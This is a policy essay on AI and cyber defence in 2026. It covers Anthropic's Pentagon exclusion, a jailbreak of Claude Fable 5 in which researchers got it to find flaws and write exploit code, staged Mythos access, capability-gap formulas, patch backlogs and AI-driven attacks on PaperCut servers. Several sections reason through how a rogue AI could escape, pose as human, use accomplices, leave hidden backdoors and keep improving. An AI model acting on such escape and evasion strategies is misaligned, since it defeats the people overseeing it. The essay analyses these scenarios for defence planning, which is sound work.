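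Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless the court overturns the ruling, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products off its systems.

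By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. By September, 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). That was fairly quick, but staff who spend months moving old work to a new supplier have less time to adopt anything new.

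The Pentagon may not be able to replace Mythos. Michael said in May that Mythos was a "separate national security moment" because it can find and repair software flaws. In an October court filing, 17 former security officials cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in the model as a sign of the harm the exclusion could do. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes the filing, in which the officials also warned that AI companies may now hesitate to set safety limits the Pentagon could dislike.

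Early reports suggested that the ban also led some defence contractors to stop using Claude, while others waited to see how the dispute would end. Under the appeals court's ruling, contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. It is uncertain whether this covers office tasks unrelated to a contract. A cautious company could avoid the question by dropping Claude everywhere, including from its own network defence.

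### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

A different part of the government cut off Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on Tuesday 9 June. On Friday afternoon, it received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off everyone.

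The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its first statement, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it, which many defenders would also ask it to do.

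Anthropic later found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. This account comes from a company that wanted its product back on sale, and the government's letter gave no specific reasons. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* notes that government reviewers thought the bypass warranted an immediate response, while security leaders began calling for the order's reversal within two days. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order barely hindered attackers, who could have used the other models.

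Vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 as well. The government let some American organisations use it again on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for others, including partners abroad, when the controls ended on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models throughout.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. The tighter limits may have mattered more than the 18 days to a small security team with only the public version.

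The law firm Steptoe advised its readers not to let anything critical depend on a single model. That is good advice, but a second American supplier might not be enough. OpenAI had to give the US government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them widely in July, so one government can delay several suppliers at once. A hospital outside the United States might want a backup model it can run on its own computers, even if that model is somewhat weaker.

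### Who gains from a restricted release?

If a new model for finding security flaws were released to everyone at once, criminals could start using it immediately, while many hospitals would still be trying to find the money for it. A restricted release gives some defenders a head start. How much that helps depends on who gets access first and how soon rivals build an equally capable model.

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release the models without safeguards against misuse. By that estimate, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. The table shows how much time this gives each group.

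| Group | Earliest access to a Mythos model | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 first partners | April 2026 | 8 to 14 months |
| About 150 further organisations | June 2026 | 6 to 12 months |
| Security teams that qualify for the larger programme | October 2026 | 2 to 8 months |
| Everyone else | Only the public version, with its blocks | None |

A team in the third group that takes six months to start using the model routinely would be ready in April 2027. If Anthropic's estimate is right, that could be two months before rivals catch up or four months after. The estimate is a guess, and Anthropic benefits when customers feel they must hurry.

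Anthropic had good reason to start with the makers of widely shared software. When Apple or the Linux developers repair a flaw, millions of users can install the repair without using Mythos themselves. But these repairs don't help with a program that one water company commissioned for its own pumps 20 years ago. The company or its supplier needs access to Mythos to find and repair flaws in that program.

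The blocks in the public version are easiest to justify when no other model can do what they prevent. If Kimi K2.7 can do the same job, a criminal can switch to it, but a technician whose employer has approved only Claude can't. Blocks on routine flaw-finding therefore probably hinder honest users more than attackers. It is much more useful to block chains of exploits that only Mythos can build.

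Restricted release can keep criminals away from the strongest model, but if that model itself went rogue, it would already have its abilities, and most institutions would have to face it with something older. On the other hand, if only 200 vetted organisations run a model, its developer has fewer places to watch and careless users have fewer chances to let it escape. So there is a good case for a restriction of a few months that begins with shared software, but the case gets weaker each month because rivals get closer while most defenders are still waiting.

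### A rogue AI needs people to trust it

Distrust would also be a problem for a rogue AI. Grace argues that a person's power depends heavily on their place in society, including whether they have a job, whether anyone listens to them and whether they are a citizen. An AI system's power would depend on society in the same way, and people may choose to give it very little. Without legal rights, for example, it could be at a disadvantage in trade and politics.

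She is writing about AI systems in general, but a fugitive AI would have an even harder time. It would need people to rent it computers, hold its money and accept deliveries. If it told them what it was, many would refuse or call the police. It could pretend to be human, which might be enough to rent a server but probably not to buy a factory, because the seller would want to meet someone in person. It could pay an accomplice to go to the meeting, but if the accomplice kept the money, the AI couldn't sue.

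This would slow a rogue AI down but might not stop it. Companies pay ransoms to criminals they have no reason to trust, and some people will do almost anything for enough money. Grace concedes that AI systems might be so useful that people employ them despite their doubts. Distrust gives little protection against an AI that already has a trusted job. If a rogue AI ran a company's accounts, it could rent servers in the company's name, and the staff would see an ordinary invoice.

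## How large a disadvantage does a delay create?

If a hospital gets its AI tools 18 months late, a rogue AI that runs on the newest model will be more capable than anything the hospital has. How much more capable depends on how fast AI improved in those 18 months. The *capability gap* is how much better the newest AI is than the AI an institution actually uses, on a stated measure. If the measured capability doubles every D months and the institution is L months behind, then

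gap = 2^(L/D)

L/D is the number of doublings the institution has missed. With a *doubling time* of 4 months, an institution 18 months behind has missed 18/4 = 4.5 doublings, so the gap is 2^4.5, or about 23.

### From months to multiples

The best-known doubling times are for the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates time horizons from 228 tasks, mostly in software and research. In its January 2026 estimates, the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The table shows the gap each pace would create.

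| Doubling time | 3 months behind | 12 months behind | 18 months behind | 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 2.0 | 17 | 71 | 296 |
| About 4 months (METR, since 2023, rounded) | 1.7 | 8 | 23 | 64 |
| About 7 months (METR, since 2019) | 1.3 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 11 |

At long lags, a small change in the doubling time changes the gap a lot. With the unrounded doubling time of 131 days, the gap at 18 months is a factor of 18 rather than 23. METR's uncertainty range for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which would put the gap between 11 and 35.

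Real models fit the middle row fairly well. METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. An institution still using the older model in November 2025 faced a 5.3-fold gap. The formula gives a 4.8-fold gap for a nine-month lag with a 4-month doubling time. This is only a rough check, since METR used both models to estimate the trend.

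METR also warns that its test has relatively few tasks that the newest models can't do. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 ranges from 170 to 729 minutes. When METR revised its set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the gap for an 18-month lag from a factor of 10 to a factor of 18. Most of the models were the same, so the increase came mainly from the change in the test.

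### A gap of 23 is not 23 times the power

The table illustrates how delays add up, but we can't use it to predict who would win a conflict. Suppose the newest AI completes half of all 23-hour tasks and the hospital's AI completes half of all one-hour tasks. That gap could be decisive if driving out an intruder takes a full day of connected work. It may hardly matter if the hospital only needs to spot a suspicious login, which takes a person ten minutes.

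METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour, and AI agents did worse on the messier tasks. A hospital network with 20-year-old software and undocumented exceptions is very messy, so both the defenders' AI and the intruder's would have trouble with it.

The size of a gap also depends on the measure. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the time horizon rose 61-fold, from 3.5 minutes to 214 minutes. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, its Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150, a gap of 24 points. Neither figure measures how much safer GPT-5 would make a hospital.

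A constant lag produces a constant ratio only while growth stays exponential. If the time horizon instead rose by a fixed 16 hours a year, an institution 12 months behind would face a twofold gap when the frontier reached 32 hours, but only a 1.5-fold gap a year later. Shorter doubling times widen the gap. If the doubling time fell from seven months to 89 days, an institution that stayed 12 months behind would see its gap grow from 3.3-fold to 17-fold.

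Few institutions have a constant lag, because they replace their tools periodically. Suppose a department installs a model that is six months old and keeps it for two years. Its lag rises from 6 months to 30, and at a 4-month doubling time its gap rises from 2.8-fold to 181-fold. The average lag of 18 months corresponds to a 23-fold gap, but an attacker who knew the department's schedule could wait until the last month, when the gap is largest.

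More computers or more money can make up for some of the disadvantage of a delay. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. One full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. For the price of one Opus run, a team could make 71 attempts with the cheaper model.

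If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^71, or about 97 per cent. But if the model couldn't do one of the steps, all 71 would fail. This may be similar to what happened to GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, which kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. So an institution with an older model can do a lot of routine checking cheaply, but it can't count on overcoming the model's limits by spending more.

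A gap might also matter little until it passes a threshold, and then matter a great deal. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian models a contest in which success depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The outcome depends on each side's ratio of the cost of a unit of effort to the value of winning. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up, but if the attacker's is lower, the defender has to do everything it can while the attacker keeps up the pressure.

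Suppose a unit of effort costs both sides £1,000. A secure network is worth £1 million to the hospital, and breaking into it is worth £50,000 to the attacker. The ratio of cost to value is 0.001 for the hospital and 0.02 for the attacker, so the attacker gives up. Better AI would reverse this only if it made the attacker's effort more than 20 times cheaper. A 23-fold gap in time horizon doesn't imply a 23-fold cut in costs, but such a cut would be just enough. An attacker who placed a higher value on breaking in would need a smaller gap.

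### How long is the adaptation buffer?

The danger of a delay also depends on how soon attackers get the capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposes the term *adaptation buffer* for the time society has to prepare after a dangerous capability first appears at the frontier and before it becomes widely available. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* for reducing the harm that a capability does at a given level of spread, because controlling the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

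Toner notes that training the best model gets more expensive each year, while matching any fixed level of ability soon gets much cheaper. Governments could track a few companies with enormous computing clusters, but they would have to watch everyone to keep people from getting an ability that runs on a gaming computer. She would therefore use the buffer to prepare, and delay the spread of dangerous models only for a while.

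The lag between open-weight and closed models is a rough measure of the buffer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest estimate, dated 16 October 2026, which puts the best open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber skills. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives a somewhat shorter lag for an earlier model.

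| Source | Open-weight models tested | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of leading models | General | 3 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of leading models since January | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
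| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The buffer for cyber skills is probably about half a year. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the buffer may have shortened since then. Epoch's latest figure can't confirm or rule this out because it comes from a different set of tests.

All these estimates measure past lags. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyber tasks as a closed model from February, but by then Claude Mythos Preview had brought a large jump in capability. On a test of building browser exploits, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57 per cent and GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent. AISI warns that the past lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match that jump. The Decoder reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 was also well behind the leading American systems in later tests.

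The measurements start at a model's release, so they leave out any months when only the developer has it. They end when the model can be downloaded, although the largest models need expensive computers to run. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year, which gives a later date for wide availability.

With a buffer of 6 to 7 months, a hospital 12 months behind would get its defensive tool 5 to 6 months after criminals could download an equally capable model. At 24 months behind, it would be exposed for about a year and a half. But some preparation doesn't require AI. A hospital can practice working on paper this month, whatever its software budget. Toner suggests teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect, planning how to recover from large cyberattacks, and stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics.

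Toner says that her argument is about people misusing AI, and that she is much less hopeful about adaptation as a defence against AI takeover. The buffer helps against criminals and against a rogue AI that runs on an open-weight model, but there is no buffer if the frontier model itself goes rogue.

### What if the rogue AI cannot improve?

Defenders would be in a better position if the rogue AI had lost access to its developer's computers. Toner notes that a cluster for training frontier models may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and an escaped AI would struggle to use such a cluster unnoticed. If it couldn't improve in any other way, its abilities would stay as they were when it escaped, while institutions kept installing newer models.

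An institution 12 months behind would then reach the rogue AI's level in 12 months, however fast AI improved in the meantime. With a 4-month doubling time, the rogue AI would be 8 times as capable as the institution's AI on the day of the escape, 4 times as capable after four months, twice as capable after eight months and equally capable after a year. Four months after that, the institution's AI would be twice as capable as the rogue AI. An institution 24 months behind would start with a 64-fold gap and need two years to close it.

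This is the most encouraging result the formula gives, but the danger is greatest at the start. The rogue AI would therefore have good reason to act early. It could break into a network in the second month and leave itself a hidden way back in, and defenders would have to find it with the better tools they had by the twelfth month.

The assumption that it can't improve may also be wrong. A fugitive might write better software around its own model, or rent enough computers to train itself a little further. If its capability doubled every R months, with R longer than D, the institution would catch up after

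L / (1 − D/R)

months. For a 12-month lag, a 4-month doubling time at the frontier and an 8-month doubling time for the rogue AI, this comes to 24 months. As R gets closer to D, the wait grows without limit.

The rogue AI could also download each new open-weight model. Six months after its escape, the best of these would be about as good as the rogue AI was when it escaped, and from then on it could stay about six months behind the frontier without training anything. An institution 12 months behind the frontier would never catch up with it. The table compares the cases for such an institution, assuming a 4-month doubling time at the frontier.

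| What the rogue AI does | Gap at escape | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot improve | 8 | 2.8 | None | Institution 8 times ahead |
| Doubles every 8 months | 8 | 4.8 | 2.8 | None |
| Uses open-weight models 6 months behind | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Keeps pace with the frontier | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A rogue AI might hesitate to hand its plans to a downloaded model, because the model would not share its aims. It could still use one as a tool, but it would have to supervise the model as people do. Institutions can download these models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* mentions that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's agents. An institution that could install each open-weight model within a month would be about seven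 months behind the frontier, and its gap in the third case would shrink to 1.2.

The last row describes a rogue AI that still has its developer's trust and computers. Time doesn't help the institution in this case. Either the institution has to shorten its lag, or someone has to discover the AI and cut off its access to the computers.

### Why an average lag can mislead

Suppose ten hospitals share a network, with nine of them 3 months behind the frontier and one 24 months behind. Their average lag is 5.1 months, which at a 4-month doubling time suggests only a 2.4-fold gap. Whether that figure is meaningful depends on how the hospitals' efforts combine.

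Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists usually assumed a community's total supply of a public good was the sum of what its members contributed. He added two other rules: the total can equal the smallest contribution, or the largest. All three rules apply to some part of defence against a rogue AI:

- *Weakest member.* If an intruder can reach everyone's patient records through any hospital, the slowest hospital sets the level of protection. The gap that matters is 64.
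- *Sum of efforts.* If the ten hospitals search different parts of a shared program for flaws, the number they find depends on all their work together. Nine good teams will find most of them, even if the tenth finds nothing.
- *Single best effort.* If the hospitals need a vaccine against a new disease, one successful laboratory is enough. Its gap might be 1.7 or less, and the slow hospital's lag in AI hardly matters.

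Varian finds that systems which depend on their weakest member become less reliable as more members join, because a larger group is likely to have a worse weakest member. If each hospital independently has a 5 per cent chance of being more than two years behind, a network of ten has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one such hospital, and a network of 100 has a chance of over 99 per cent.

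The rules also change members' incentives. In Varian's model, when the outcome depends on the members' total effort or on the best single effort, the member with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free-ride. When the outcome depends on the weakest member, nobody gains by doing more than that member does. A large hospital might therefore get more protection from paying for a small clinic's AI than from improving its own.

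*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested such predictions on people. As theory predicted, subjects free-rode least when the smallest contribution decided the outcome and most when the largest did. That is mildly encouraging for shared networks. But a clinic that lacks the money for security staff isn't free-riding, and knowing that everyone depends on it won't help it catch up.

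Many real defences depend on both the best defender and the weakest. One excellent team can write a patch for software that 10,000 hospitals use, but each hospital still has to install it, and an intruder needs to find only one hospital that hasn't.

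## What does cyber defence show about who adapts faster?

Cyber defence is the best-measured test of who adapts faster, because attackers and defenders both use AI already and many people record what happens. Announced software flaws usually get a public number and a date, suppliers date their fixes, and security companies scan millions of machines to see which ones still lack the fixes. I know of no comparable records for AI manipulation or biological attacks.

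The *patch gap* is the time between a supplier releasing a fix and users installing it. The *time to exploit* is the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attack that uses it. Suppose a supplier announces a flaw and releases the fix on the same day. If attackers start using the flaw 5 days later and a hospital takes 43 days to install the fix, the hospital is exposed for 38 days.

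### Which steps has AI made faster?

A flaw in widely used software goes through five steps before it stops being dangerous:

1. Somebody finds a possible flaw.
2. Somebody checks that it is real and reports it to the people who maintain the software.
3. The maintainers write and test a fix.
4. They release the fix.
5. Everyone who runs the software installs it.

AI has made finding software flaws much faster. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla later ran Claude Mythos on Firefox 150 and found 271 flaws before the release, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Fixing a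 flaw before release is the best possible result if the flaw is new, because no user has to install a fix. Users of earlier versions that contain the flaw still have to update.

AI can write fixes too. In August 2025, seven teams entered automated systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs, and repaired 43. But no hospital depended on the altered programs, so a repair could not stop a ward's computers from working.

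In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that progress used to be limited by how quickly people could find software flaws, and was now limited by how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them. Those later steps still depend heavily on people.

### What happened to the flaws that Glasswing found

One example is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected defenders its Mythos model. Anthropic also uses its models to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

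| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws the maintainers had fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a fix rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Most of the findings haven't reached them yet. By November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376.

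The totals probably make the backlog look worse than it is. Some reported flaws aren't real, and maintainers may reasonably decide not to fix others. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without the independent check. The totals also leave out flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own products, which a company like Microsoft can order its own engineers to fix.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, checked the dashboard's totals against Anthropic's more detailed public ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, he reports that the ledger listed only 202 flaws as fixed when the dashboard showed 421. By November he could find 217 fixes, while the dashboard showed 629, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. I can't tell which count is more accurate,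 but by either one, the great majority of reported flaws had no fix.

Garrity also found that Claude overrated the danger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity.

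Anthropic says that 94.2 per cent of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real. Even if that is true, maintainers could still waste a lot of work, because the figure includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had fixes and that Anthropic refused to release details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, he also rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

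The backlog is more dangerous if other models can find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has several times seen AI tools find a flaw and another researcher then find it independently. An attacker could do the same while the first report waits in a queue.

### How long do both sides take?

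The newest large set of figures on patch installation comes from Verizon, the American telecoms company, which studied more than 13,000 organisations. It looked at flaws that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists as known to have been used by attackers. The median time to fix such a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43, and the share that organisations fully fixed fell from 38 per cent to 26 per cent (reported by CyberScoop). Verizon starts counting when somebody detects the flaw on an organisation's machines, so 43 days is only a rough measure of the patch gap.

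The slowdown came from a heavier workload, not from AI. CPO Magazine notes that the data cover November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to fix, up from 11. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the number of cases, counting each flaw on each machine separately, rose 78 per cent, from 296 million to 527 million, while proactive fixes rose by about 30 per cent. Even in well-run programmes, 60 to 70 per cent of cases involving listed flaws were still open after a week, according to CISO Platform.

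Attackers seem to be getting faster, but estimates of their speed depend on what is measured. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) reports two estimates from the security company Rapid7. For serious flaws that attackers used in 2025, Rapid7 put the mean time to exploit at 28.5 days, down from 61 a year earlier. It put the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list at 5 days, down from 8.5.

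The Zero Day Clock, a website that charts the time to exploit, gives an even shorter figure of less than two days. KnowBe4's *Great Patching Lessons To Learn From The Zero Day Clock* cites it as a reason to patch faster, but it should be read with caution. The figure covers only the flaws that attackers use, which are fewer than 2 per cent of those publicly known, so it doesn't predict how quickly all flaws will be exploited. Most of the flaws attackers use are *zero-days*, which they exploit before the supplier has a fix or even knows about the flaw. If the average counts these as taking no time, it will be short even if attackers need much longer for the rest.

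A series like this can also appear to fall when nothing has changed. Suppose that, of the flaws they eventually exploit, attackers first use half within a week of announcement and the other half after two years. For flaws announced last month, attackers have used only the first half so far, so the average looks like a few days. Two years later, the average for the same month would be about a year. Any chart that groups flaws by announcement date needs to correct for this.

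Any particular hospital is also unlikely to be the first organisation attacked through a given flaw. An older study, Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, followed 18,000 flaws and found that defenders fixed half of the vulnerable machines within about a month of a patch, while attacks took two and a half months to reach half their peak spread. On those figures, defenders were usually ahead.

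I doubt this is still true for the most dangerous flaws. Abbasi (2026), in *Threat Research Report*, studied critical flaws that attackers had exploited in the previous four years, and found that manual patching was too slow 88 per cent of the time. His employer, Qualys, sells tools that automate patching, so it gains from that conclusion. He also found that attackers were ready to exploit half of these flaws before any patch existed, and faster patching can't prevent an attack that comes before the patch.

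AI has most changed the time attackers need to prepare. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites earlier research in which skilled people took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. In November 2026, Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant said that at least one operation no longer needs a person to do this after a patch is released, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Defenders may therefore have to race to install a patch almost as soon as it comes out.

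### Lohn and Jackson's model

Four years earlier, Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson had worked out what faster AI would do to each part of this race. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, begin with discovery. They assume that a tester finds flaws in a program at a rate of

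R = C × t^(−α)

a week, where t is the number of weeks spent searching. C is the rate at the start, and α is how quickly the remaining flaws get harder to find.

For a simple automated method that feeds random inputs to a program, C is about 85 and α is about 3. If the search runs from week 1, the formula gives about 43 flaws in total, nearly all in the first few weeks. For a group of human researchers, C is only about 6 but α is about 0.4. In the model, they find about 97 flaws in the first year and about 416 in ten years, and they never run out.

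Defenders benefit from running the simple method faster, since they can find all the flaws it will ever find before they release the program. Running the human-like method faster could be bad for them, because it keeps finding flaws that they have to fix and attackers might use. Mythos looks more like the human-like method, since many of the flaws it found had gone unnoticed for 10 to 15 years.

The conclusion that better discovery might do more harm than good is too pessimistic if attackers have the same AI, because the flaws are there for them to find whether or not defenders look. Still, the Glasswing backlog is what one would expect from the model behind that conclusion.

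The second part of the model is about patching. The share of machines that attackers can break into at a given time is

(share still unpatched) × (chance that a working attack exists)

One model of software patching uses the formula 1 − e^(−t/144) for the share of machines that have installed a fix t days after it becomes available, so half have installed it after about 100 days. The model's other delays are fitted to earlier studies. In the model, when a flaw is announced before a fix exists, the share of machines that attackers can exploit rises to 41 per cent after 55 days and is still 8.5 per cent after a year.

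The table gives approximate results from their equations for day 100, when AI speeds up different parts of the race.

| What changes | Machines attackers can break into on day 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37 per cent |
| Fixes take no time to write | 31 per cent |
| People install fixes five times faster | 10 per cent |
| Attacks take no time to write | 60 per cent |
| Attacks and fixes both take no time to write | 50 per cent |
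| Attacks take no time, and people install fixes five times faster | 15 per cent |
| Attacks and fixes take no time, and people install fixes five times faster | 3 per cent |

AI that writes both attacks and fixes instantly leaves defenders worse off, because installing the fixes takes as long as ever. Installing fixes five times faster helps defenders far more than writing them instantly. The equations give a roughly fourfold reduction in exposed machines, which Lohn and Jackson misstate in their summary for policymakers as a decrease of "400 percent"; a decrease of 100 per cent would leave no machines exposed.

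They warn that the model is very uncertain. It uses installation data from 2015, and many organisations now install fixes faster. It also treats every machine as equally likely to get a fix on any given day. But phones and browsers update themselves within days, while an old hospital machine may never update, so the true share of exposed machines would probably fall quickly at first and then hardly at all. Three per cent can also still be a lot of machines. If 10,000 hospitals each ran one such machine, 300 would still be exposed.

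### The attack on PaperCut servers

A campaign in late summer 2026 showed how little time defenders can have to respond to newly disclosed flaws. PaperCut is a program that schools, companies and other organisations use to manage printing. On 27 August, its maker warned of two flaws and released a fixed version. On the afternoon of 31 August, an attacker who probably spoke Russian began working on an attack. GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through its own network of sensors, reconstructed what happened next.

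The attacker broke into a real server less than four hours after starting. The next morning, hundreds of AI agents began the main campaign, breaking into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the evening of 2 September, they had broken into at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers were in education.

A person directed the agents, so this was not a rogue AI. The attacker chose the targets, and at one point the software paused for permission to continue. Blackpoint Cyber, a second security company, traced the same campaign to files that recorded "user interruptions" (*Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*). The attacker also told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but 20 of the 440 servers were in those countries, and GreyNoise doesn't know why.

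The person running the campaign also slowed it down. GreyNoise found delays of several days between the first break-in and full control of a victim's network, and attributed them to the attacker not having got round to it. The takeovers themselves took between 5 and 144 minutes. A rogue AI would not have to wait for a person, so it might have done much more damage in the same three days.

The defenders did best at preventing full control, which the attacker achieved at only 12 organisations, about 3 per cent of those identified. GreyNoise takes this as a sign that ordinary security measures still work, and it saw Cloudflare, a company that filters internet traffic, block at least one of the attacks. But 3 per cent isn't a fair measure of how well the defences held, because the attacker had not followed up every break-in when GreyNoise last looked.

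An organisation that installed the print server update within three days would have been safe from this campaign, even without a better AI model than the attacker's, which came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One that took Verizon's median of 43 days would have been exposed for more than five weeks after the attacks began.

### What defenders have changed since April

Suppliers now release far more fixes. Microsoft published about 100 a month in 2025, but more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Microsoft credits AI for most of the increase. A hospital can install each month's fixes as a single batch, but somebody still has to check that the batch doesn't break anything. In April, a faulty Microsoft update made some servers restart repeatedly.

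Some suppliers have also shortened the wait between fixes. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates. The OpenSSH team decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, because in some cases two researchers had found the same flaw. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its own engineers have finished testing them. This shortens the third and fourth steps but passes the risk of a bad patch to the customer.

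The US government has tried to get patches installed faster. On 10 June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let lower-risk ones wait, giving AI as one of its reasons. Agencies previously had 15 days to fix flaws in systems connected to the internet and about two weeks for those on CISA's list, according to Automox, which sells patching software. If a flaw meets all four of CISA's criteria, they now have three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. CISA set a three-day deadline for an OpenSSH flaw it added to the list on 9 November.

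It makes sense to fix a few flaws first. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws that received a public number in 2026, only about 200 had reached CISA's list by mid-November, or about 1 in 475. But the list records flaws that attackers have already used, and most attackers are people with limited time. If AI let them exploit the other 94,800 with little effort, the list would be a much worse guide to what needs fixing.

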